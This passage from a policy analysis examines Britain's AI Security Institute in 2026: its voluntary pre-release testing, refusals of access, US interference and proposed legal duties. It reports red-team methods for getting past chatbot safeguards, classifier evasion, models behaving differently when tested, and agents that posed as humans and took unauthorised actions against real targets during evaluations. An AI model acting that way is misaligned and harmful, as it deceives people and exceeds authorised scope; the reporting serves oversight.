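Parliamentarians found other gaps in 2026. At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system before deployment. He cited the legal conditions on automated decision-making, but said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release. She told him that three regulators had appeared before the committee and none could approve or refuse a new AI product. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether the government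 had completed the regulatory gap analysis that the committee's predecessor requested in 2023. Narayan had not seen a single analysis for AI as a whole. His department had looked at particular harms, and his main example of its findings was the gap in the rules on chatbots.

In the June debate, Lord Holmes asked Lloyd what would happen in a field with no competent regulator. The Tony Blair Institute had given education technology as an example of such a field. Lloyd replied that consistency was not always the most important principle, but did not say who would act. The Bishop of Hereford argued that the systems underlying many applications should themselves be regulated, because the gravest risks were not confined to one sector. Clement-Jones cited a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement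 powers. This is good evidence that the public wants enforcement, but it does not show whether the regulator should start from the model or its use.

Ministers had a reasonable case for most AI. But Narayan's "vast majority" and Lloyd's "most" left room for exceptions, and neither minister explained how a sector regulator would deal with a dangerous ability in a model that has no users yet.

### Access without a law

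Ministers also argued that AISI was already doing what a law would be meant to do. Lloyd told peers in January 2026 that it had tested more than 30 models by working closely with developers, and that the government thought this "the best way to proceed". In February, Onwurah asked Narayan whether he planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. He replied that he had seen no reason to think changing its institutional design would improve its access or abilities, but that he would keep the question under review.

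He gave a fuller defence to the Business and Trade Committee in July. He said Britain had secured access by using "state capacity as the driver of the outcome rather than regulatory specification". To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had access to models before release because of a statute. He said Britain was the only other country whose government could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI at that stage, so anyone proposing a different method would have to show that it would work better. He did not rule out a statute "at some point". His claim that voluntary access got results is slightly different from the claim that AISI could adapt faster than legislation. He had come closest to making the second claim in February, when he praised AISI's expertise and criticised static regulation in the same answer.

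The absence of statutory access elsewhere is weak evidence, because hardly anyone had tried it. Narayan spoke less than four weeks before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers under the AI Act. His claim about Britain's existing access is stronger, and it would be foolish for a government to risk losing that access. But he did not explain why companies that already cooperated would stop if the law required them to continue.

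One possible explanation, from the Tony Blair Institute, is that companies might trust AISI less if it became a regulator, and might fear that other countries would copy British demands for access to their most sensitive information. The institute proposed establishing AISI in law as an independent technical body and giving enforcement to another organisation. On that view, the risks come from making AISI an enforcer or demanding too much, and a modest duty on companies to give access could avoid both.

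Maynard also questioned how good the voluntary access was. He told Narayan that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration, and had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. If Maynard was right about the testing period, a statute could help by setting a minimum length for it.

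The government had once been more doubtful about relying on companies' goodwill. In February 2024 the department warned that competition could make their commercial incentives diverge from the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage if more firms built highly capable systems. Whittlestone and colleagues feared that such arrangements would also make officials too deferential to the companies. Also in February 2024, Kyle, then in opposition, promised a statutory code that would require AI companies to share their test results, as Edwards and Bond recorded.

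Peers drew opposite lessons from Anthropic's decisions to let AISI test Claude Mythos and to withhold the model from general release. Lord Watson warned that a company more intent on profit might release such a model. A few minutes later, Lord Young of Acton took Anthropic's approach to AISI as proof that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. Rules are usually made general because one company's conduct cannot show how others will behave.

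### Models that Britain cannot stop

Maynard suggested to Narayan that Britain could not prevent these models from being released. Narayan agreed and added that Britain could not stop capable models from China either, where developers were increasingly releasing them openly. He said the country would have to concentrate on "understanding, mitigating and adapting" because it could no longer expect to contain the technology. In 2024, the Tony Blair Institute had similarly noted that delaying a model only in Britain would do little for safety, since most development happens elsewhere.

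This is a serious objection to a law that lets ministers block a release, but a much weaker one to a duty to provide access or information. Narayan told the committee that AISI shares its findings with the National Cyber Security Centre, which uses them to help protect critical infrastructure. If Britain cannot stop a dangerous model, it needs early warning even more, and therefore some guarantee of getting it. But Britain would struggle to enforce such a duty against a Chinese developer that published its model online.

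### Investment and the United States

Starmer's action plan was a bid for investment. Malay Mail's *Starmer announces 'pro-growth' economic plan* (2025) reports that he promised to cut red tape to attract billions of pounds and offered businesses political stability. The implied concern was that heavy regulation in general would drive companies away. In the reported passages, he did not apply this concern to a testing duty on a few large laboratories.

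Ministers did not consistently treat regulation as an obstacle to growth. Lloyd told peers in June 2026 that there was no trade-off between the two. Blair McDougall, a business minister who appeared alongside Narayan in July, was asked whether Britain needed to change its rules to attract investment. He said the most pronounced problem was the shortage of finance for growing companies, and argued that testing autonomous ships in a sandbox could provide the regulatory certainty that leads to investment. In the June debate, Lord Black of Brentwood, a newspaper executive, argued that large technology companies would not leave over proportionate rules. As evidence, he cited Google's recent announcement that it would give publishers worldwide more control over the use of their work, which followed binding requirements from Britain's competition authority.

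Young made the narrower argument that compliance costs would favour large companies over small ones. A high compute threshold is one of the better ways to address this because it exempts small companies. The Tony Blair Institute likewise wanted an initial law to cover only well-resourced developers. The investment argument therefore supports a narrow trigger, such as a high compute threshold.

No minister in these debates and hearings argued that Britain should refrain from legislating because the United States had refrained. That explanation came from unnamed Labour sources, and Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), a law firm's note, treated it as a reported wish that could easily change. When Lord Rook asked in February 2026 whether Britain was tying itself too closely to Washington, Narayan called the United States a "very key ally" but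 listed the other governments he had been meeting. In July he conceded that Britain's options were limited because none of the three companies was incorporated or trained its models in the country, although he had told the human rights committee that many of Google's Gemini teams worked in London.

In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute had openly cited the absence of similar American regulation as a reason to focus on how people used AI and leave the models alone for the time being. It also recommended aligning any British law with both American and European rules. Alignment would have been easier by the spring of 2026, because California and New York had both enacted thresholds of 10^26 operations. Britain could have copied the figure and asked for similar reports without adding much to what the largest American developers already had to prepare. A duty to submit models to AISI before release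 would have gone further than either state's law, and ministers could still reasonably have worried about Washington's reaction to it.

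## How does Britain test models without a legal trigger?

AISI does part of what a compute threshold does elsewhere by selecting a small number of the most advanced models for close examination, often before release. No statute specifies which models to select or requires developers to supply them, so AISI relies on developers' agreement.

### Mandate, money and staff

The science department, DSIT, set out AISI's role in a November 2023 policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. AISI would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out safety research, and set up voluntary channels for companies, governments and researchers to share information. DSIT stated that AISI was "not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

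DSIT gave two reasons for having a state testing body. The leading companies were running most of the evaluations of their own models, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Tests related to national security also require very sensitive knowledge, which DSIT thought only governments could use.

AISI still has no legal powers over developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. Changing that would take legislation. AISI also cannot delay or block a release, and no statute entitles it to publish its findings over a developer's objection. It can freely test and write about a model that anyone can download. With an unreleased model, it presumably has to respect the terms on which it got access, and a developer that felt betrayed could refuse to share its next model.

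AISI has money and skilled staff. DSIT (2026) put AISI's funding at £240 million in a research budget covering the four financial years to 2029–30, an average of about £60 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports £360 million, which presumably includes earlier years. The American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

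AISI's technical team grew from just over 30 people in May 2024 to more than 100 by the time of DSIT's 2026 report. AISI pays staff below the senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times found that many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Voluntary testing depends on recruits like these, because developers have little reason to open their models to testers who know less than their own engineers.

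Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the staff had "always focused on", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. He said their work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

That account slightly simplified the past. In 2023 DSIT had named four areas for AISI's early evaluations: dual-use capabilities (abilities that could help attackers as well as legitimate users), societal impacts, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of human control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy. Kyle left bias to other parts of his department and gave AISI a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. This narrowed what AISI tests for but did not change its powers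 over developers.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, said in September 2026 that the institute tests models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This criterion is a trigger of a kind, closer to a capability threshold than to a compute threshold. But it has no numerical cutoff, and an outsider cannot check whether a particular model meets it.

Until AISI has the model, it must also rely partly on what the developer chooses to tell it about any jump in ability. In practice, AISI and the developer choose together which models to test, and the developer can decline, as Anthropic did that month with Claude Mythos 5.1. Kyle promised that AISI would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". AISI needs no permission to download a model with openly published weights, but by then everyone else can download it too.

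Judgement has a clear advantage over a fixed compute threshold in deciding when to retest a model. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) retested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, using a newer version. The newer version did noticeably better, and AISI warned that large gains do not always coincide with a new release. A compute threshold would have covered both versions if their training had passed it, but a regulator could not have learned from the FLOP count that the model needed retesting.

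The major developers give AISI access to their models before deployment under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The October 2026 article reported that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. De Zoete told the Commons Business and Trade Committee that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*.

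AISI often receives a different version of a model from the one customers will use. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* describes researchers removing many of the restrictions found in public versions, because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got round it.

However, companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their top models, according to The New York Times. Developers can also leave AISI very little time for testing, as Charlie Maynard complained when he questioned Narayan in July.

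Britain tests models in two broad ways. In capability tests, researchers give a model a difficult task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets. In safeguard tests, a "red team" acts as an attacker and tries to make the model help with something it should refuse. The New York Times watched four staff members do this in London in May 2026. When the chatbot refused their direct requests for help with a biological weapon, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team had recently taken about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice.

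AISI also studies the reliability of the tests themselves, examining whether models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. If a model is more cautious during testing, a good result may be weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

AISI then sends its findings to the developer and to parts of the British government, including the national security agencies. The public sees much less. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that, until December 2025, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers.

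Secrecy makes Parliament's oversight more important, but MPs have found it hard to exercise. In July 2026, the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that nearly two months later AISI had offered only a date during Parliament's recess. Byrne wrote that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament.

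British AI law does not require the developer to act on what AISI sends it, so the developer can ignore the report or release the model without fixing the weakness. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that companies do respond: "They try to fix it, report something back to us".

### Thresholds that the companies write

Outside AISI, Britain has relied on capability thresholds that developers set for themselves. At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments organised. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, China's Zhipu and France's Mistral.

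Each company promised to define the point at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It also promised to explain how it would stay below that point, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The companies' thresholds mostly describe dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice substantial help towards making a biological weapon. Because each company writes its own thresholds, two developers with equally capable models can disagree about whether either model has crossed one.

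Signatories to the commitments agreed only to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments. Most of the leading developers are American, so the text gave Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) no particular claim to see their models. AISI tried to influence the companies' thresholds by other means, and in September 2024 it announced an invitation-only conference where developers and researchers would work on the design of these safety frameworks.

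Compliance has been uneven. The companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. The largest American developers did so, although xAI had only a draft. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that missed the deadline. It is harder to tell whether companies have followed their frameworks, because the commitments created no body to check. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promise of transparency by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety testing. Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments, and no official was responsible for settling the dispute.

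The commitments have probably helped most by getting companies to write down what they consider too dangerous, so outsiders can hold them to it. They are a weak substitute for a legal threshold, because each company sets its own threshold, judges whether its model has reached it, and can change it later.

### What the tests have shown

AISI's best-known results concern cyberattacks. Its "cyber ranges" are simulated small-business networks in which the model starts with a foothold and must plan and carry out the rest of the attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In AISI's tests the following month, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower",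 which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from three successes to six could be partly luck, because ten attempts is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts, and about 26% to 88% for six. The first solution of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved. Both networks were undefended, so these results do not show that the model could break into a company that was watching for intruders.

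In AISI's tests, models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks less than 9% of the time in 2023 and about 50% of the time in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2025, a model also completed for the first time a task that would normally require up to ten years of experience. A government that tested only models above a compute threshold could have produced the same figures, but it would have needed the staff and methods that AISI built up.

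The evidence that testing makes products safer is weaker, partly because so much of it is private. Narayan said in a March 2026 written answer, published by Parallel Parliament, that AISI had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models. The number identified does not show how many the developers fixed, or whether they would have found them without AISI.

In September 2025, Anthropic gave a more specific account of one collaboration. The company had let AISI and its American counterpart attack early versions of its classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous material. The testers found ways to disguise harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic said it restructured the safeguard in response, because patching the individual flaw would have left it open to the same kind of attack. This account is the company's own and does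 not separate AISI's contribution from the Americans', but it describes a specific weakness and the design change that followed, which most claims about voluntary testing do not.

The tests have also created risks. In early August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its cyber evaluations. One agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval for malicious code it had written to run on a live website, The Indian Express reported. AISI said some of the agents' activity had targeted real people and organisations. Narayan said the actions had failed and that AISI had quickly stopped them. AISI learned something important about how these models behave, but it exposed outsiders to an experiment they knew nothing about. A law that compelled developers to submit models for testing would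 not remove that risk, and might add to it by increasing the number of tests.

AISI's findings have influenced the government's view of the danger. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham read MPs a conclusion from a letter AISI had sent him, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though AISI remained highly uncertain. AISI also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham still only asked developers to be transparent, and he offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

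### What trust makes possible

The Tony Blair Institute had warned that companies might trust AISI less if it became a regulator. Narayan made a related argument in his March answer, saying that close collaboration allowed AISI and the developers to share information that reduces risk.

The argument is plausible for some kinds of information. A statute can require a company to hand over a finished model and answer written questions. It is harder to draft a duty that makes engineers explain their worries about an unfinished safeguard, or try a fix and resubmit it for another attack. Those exchanges are most useful while a design can still change. A company that expected fines for what it revealed would probably have its lawyers check every answer first. Anthropic's work on its classifiers is the best public example of what such openness can achieve.

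Companies also benefit from voluntary testing. AISI can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private firm would find difficult or impossible to obtain, and the developer does not have to pay a fine or delay a launch if the results are bad. These benefits may explain why Anthropic gave AISI, but no other government body outside the United States, access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, which it could hardly have done if it had first had to issue a formal demand and wait out an appeal.

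It is much less clear that compulsion would have done worse. The European Commission can demand weights and source code, which is more than AISI is known to receive routinely, but its enforcement powers are too new to show whether companies become more guarded with a regulator that can punish them. A law can also coexist with cooperation, as it does in banking, where banks regularly talk informally to supervisors who can compel answers.

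The voluntary record is also limited as evidence because developers had reason to expect a British law for most of AISI's existence. Some companies may have cooperated to show that a law was unnecessary, or to influence what it said. If so, the prospect of a law produced part of the success that ministers attribute to trust, and cooperation could decline now that the government has dropped the bill from its programme.

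Trust between AISI and a developer also does not protect AISI's access when a third party has more influence over the developer. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, and the agreements gave AISI no legal means of insisting on access.

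## What happened when Britain was refused access to models?

Since its first year, AISI has had trouble getting access to some models before their release. In 2024 and 2025 critics blamed the developers. In 2026 the American government also intervened, first with a legal order that cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models. Later, according to press reports, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before Britain did. These episodes are the best available evidence on whether voluntary testing can replace a legal duty, because they show what happens when someone has a reason to withhold a model.

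### Doubts about the developers, 2024 and 2025

In its May 2024 report on AI governance, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed concern at suggestions that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The Bletchley summit had produced an agreement on such testing six months earlier. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish the developer's reasons. The report named none, so it is evidence of a problem but does not show how many companies had refused.

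The committee's remedy would have required no power over the companies, because officials know which models AISI asked for and which it received, and could publish a list. When the most important refusal came two years later, the public learned of it largely through the *Financial Times*.

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025 is weaker evidence of a refusal, because the 60 parliamentarians objected mainly to the lack of published details about its safety tests. Google replied that AISI and other outside testers checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. Both statements can be true, because AISI could have received the model after its release, and Google did not have to publish what the testers found. The commitments Google had signed in Seoul set no deadline for giving government testers a model, so the parliamentarians had no clear rule to hold the company to.

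A statute could have helped in both cases by setting how long before release a developer had to supply its model, and by making refusal an offence that somebody had to investigate. There is no sign that the American government was asking developers to withhold models from British testers in either year, so a company that wanted to comply could have done so.

### The American order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026 the voluntary system was working well. Anthropic gave AISI its Mythos Preview model in April. About a week after the model was announced, the UK government shared the results in an open letter to British business leaders, warning that AISI had never tested a model so capable at cyberattacks. The letter also said AISI now thought frontier models' abilities were doubling every four months, down from eight. On 20 May a minister told Parliament, in an exchange published by Westminster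 Brief, that AISI was one of very few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the US Department of Commerce had ordered it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers, days after releasing them (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*).

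The order came too late to prevent AISI from testing both models before release. According to the record on Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords on 16 June that AISI was among a handful of organisations with pre-release access, and a peer replied that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes. But if AISI had only interim results on the two models, as Charlie Maynard later told Narayan, the order would have made it harder to finish the work. The order reportedly covered AISI's British staff as well as other foreigners, but it is unclear whether they had to stop work.

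The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the controls on Fable 5 ended in July, which may be when users regained access.

Unlike every other episode in this record, the order had legal force. While it was in effect, Anthropic could not have chosen to keep AISI connected without breaking American law.

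### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. The best evidence is a letter in which AISI director Henry de Zoete told Liam Byrne of the Business and Trade Committee that Anthropic had made clear at the release "that no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). De Zoete did not say in the quoted passage whether AISI had asked for the model or whether anyone had refused.

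Accounts differ on why Britain was refused access to the model. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it while giving it to comparable American organisations. British officials told the newspaper that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. This implies that the company needed, or at least wanted, official agreement before sharing the model. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic held the model back because it expected Washington to object.

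The *Financial Times* called this the first time a major model had been withheld from AISI before launch. ITPro said only that AISI had never before been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, which is the safer claim given what the Commons committee heard in 2024.

Yet AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same week, as the Cabinet Office pointed out when journalists asked about Anthropic. De Zoete repeated the point to Byrne, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. So either Washington had no general objection to British testing at the start of September, or OpenAI had already satisfied Washington.

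Anthropic did not single out Britain. The Next Web reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had begun testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, but still did not have Mythos 5.1.

Commentators drew different lessons. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more refusals because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He argued that Washington could therefore see a British-led network of testing bodies as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If McBride is right, mandatory testing could make Washington more suspicious, because it is more clearly an attempt to govern than voluntary testing is.

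Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was more concerned about the quality of the testing. He noted that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI, its American counterpart. If only American agencies see a model before release, CAISI has to find the model's dangers without AISI's help.

### The White House's request

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico, citing anonymous sources, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

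A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". GPT-6 Astra seems to be an exception, unless American agencies tested it first and finished early enough for AISI to test it before release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, so nobody outside government could check.

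The official said the aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. On that account, the White House wanted to go first and did not intend to exclude Britain permanently. But the order of testing matters when the time before release is short. If American agencies finish on the day a model goes on sale, AISI can test the public version like any other customer, but it has lost the chance to find a flaw before attackers can use it. It may also have to test with the public version's safeguards in place.

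The Indian Express noted that British ministers never publicly confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The evidence for the September request is therefore weaker than de Zoete's letter, although unnamed officials in both countries gave matching accounts.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI testing before release | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | Yes | AISI's published results |
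| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Yes, but briefly | Minister in the Lords; Maynard on the length of testing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to US organisations | No | De Zoete's letter; Anthropic's announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes | De Zoete's letter; Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Unnamed American and British officials |
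| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted at first | Under way by 12 October | Narayan's speech |

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the news a big win for Britain.

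Narayan spoke at Imperial College London the next day and confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access". The talks took place at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

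"Retain" suggests that Britain had never lost its access, which is hard to reconcile with the case of Mythos 5.1. Journalists described the same events as a loss and a recovery. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* described the reversal of a White House "ban" after lobbying by Narayan, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* wrote that AISI had resumed testing after the Trump administration blocked all testers outside the United States. Politico, however, had reported a request that Britain wait, for which "ban" is too strong a word.

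Narayan's announcement also showed less than the headlines implied, because it concerned Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the White House's reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. In the reported remarks, he did not name a model from either company. Google had already announced Argon and planned to restrict it to vetted cybersecurity experts, so AISI was testing it ahead of wider release. When reporters asked about access more generally, Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

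Chi Onwurah had asked Narayan on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The letter was about OpenAI agents that had hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and it did not mention Mythos 5.1. In his October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the day's security measures placed no obligation on AI developers. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described AISI's way of working as having been under threat, and argued that it should prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers.

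### Could a legal duty have kept access open?

If Parliament had passed the short testing bill that Peter Kyle described in November 2024, the bill could have barred developers from offering their most capable models in Britain until AISI had had them for 14 days. This would have been a condition on sale, which is the easiest kind of duty for Britain to enforce against a foreign company because the company has to enter the British market to earn money there.

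The condition would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic supplied the model only to American organisations and so had no British sale to delay. Feryal Clark, then a minister in the science department, stated the government's usual preference for regulating AI where people use it in a July 2025 written answer about statutory powers for AISI (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That approach would not have helped either, because a sector regulator has nothing to inspect if no British organisation has the model. Criminals who got hold of it could still use it to attack British hospitals.

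A condition on sale might have given AISI something nearly as useful. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the same day, and presumably wanted to sell it in Britain. Alex Stamos, the security executive, told Hendrix in June that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the same base, and that Anthropic had retrained Fable to refuse offensive requests and added a separate filter. If the 5.1 models are related in the same way, a law could have required Anthropic to submit Fable 5.1 along with the less restricted model behind it. Parliament would have had to write the duty to cover the underlying model as well as the product on sale, and Washington might still have objected.

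Parliament could also have written a wider duty, requiring any company that sells a model in Britain to give AISI all its most capable ones. Anthropic would then have had to supply Mythos 5.1 or risk fines, and perhaps the suspension of its other British sales. But a suspension would hurt British customers, who would lose tools that their competitors abroad could still use. As Narayan had conceded, the three leading companies are based abroad and train their models there, so the threat would rest mainly on the value of the British market. That value is unlikely to be enough when the American government objects. In June Anthropic switched off two new models for all customers worldwide to comply with Washington, and it would hardly have defied the same government to keep one medium-sized market.

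If British law had required Anthropic to supply its models to AISI, the American order in June banning access by foreigners would have forced the company to break one law or the other, even if it was willing to share them. Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed the American order, because its headquarters, executives and most important computing capacity are in the United States. Parliament could exempt developers whose own government forbids them to share a model, but the duty would then lapse whenever the United States issued a formal ban. Without an exemption, Britain could fine a company for obeying an order it could not lawfully refuse, and still not get the model.

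The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid people doing business in Britain from complying with certain foreign trade controls, and ministers used it in 1982 against American sanctions over a Soviet gas pipeline. But the Act is aimed at foreign rules that apply to conduct outside the foreign country's own territory. It would probably be of little use if Anthropic decided in San Francisco to cut off access to a model running on American servers, because the company would be acting inside the United States.

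A statute would have been most useful against the September request. The White House reportedly asked the companies to wait rather than ordering them to. A company with no legal duty to Britain has little reason to refuse a request from its own government, but a statute would have let it reply that British law required it to share the model. The White House would then have had to drop the request or issue a formal order, which would have been public and which the company might have challenged in court. The administration showed in June that it was willing to issue such an order, so a British duty would have made blocking AISI harder but not impossible.

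The company could also have satisfied both governments by releasing the model later in Britain. Suppose American agencies need 20 days and AISI needs 14. If the company launches in the United States on day 20 and gives AISI the model that day, AISI can finish testing before a British release on day 34, and the company has respected the White House's wish to go first. But British businesses wait two extra weeks for each major model, and AISI's warnings come after people in the United States have started using it. Cyberattacks cross borders easily, so testing before the British release is much less valuable against them than testing before the first release anywhere.

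By September, the European Commission could fine developers under the AI Act, the kind of law that Britain lacked. Yet ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had no more access to Mythos 5.1 than AISI did. This suggests that a statute does not guarantee access when the US government has a say. But this is only one case, and it does not test the law directly. The Commission enforces the AI Act, whereas ENISA had negotiated access to Mythos 5 as a cybersecurity agency, and Anthropic had not put Mythos 5.1 on the European market.

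Diplomacy appears to have restored British access in October. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access directly with other governments and run frontier models on computers in Britain, to protect against a "foreign kill switch". The most useful guarantee for AISI would be an American exemption allowing its staff to keep testing during an export ban. Parliament cannot grant that exemption. A British law requiring testing could make the exemption harder to negotiate if the American government resented the requirement, or easier if Britain offered to accept American test results in return.

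In his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that early laws protecting child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the means to enforce them, and that the first four factory inspectors, appointed in 1833, began to change that. He was right that laws need capable institutions, and AISI is one. But the 1833 Act also gave its inspectors the right to enter factories, and AISI has no equivalent right to access models, even when a developer refuses for commercial reasons and Washington has no objection.

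According to Inc. Russia, AISI wrote to Andy Burnham in November that companies were increasingly using their most powerful models internally for months before release, and that some might never reach the market. If Britain required access only as a condition of sale, a developer could use such a model in its own research indefinitely without showing it to AISI. To cover these models, Britain would need a duty that begins during training or at first internal use, and would have to enforce it against companies whose models and computers are mostly abroad.

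## What legal triggers are now proposed in Britain?

Between September and the start of December 2026, two parliamentary committees, a backbench MP, several peers and the government proposed new powers or rules for AI. None of the published accounts of these proposals includes a training compute threshold. The MP's bill covers compute, but only so that officials can monitor who supplies and buys computing power. Most of the proposals are clearer about who would make decisions than about which models those decisions would cover.

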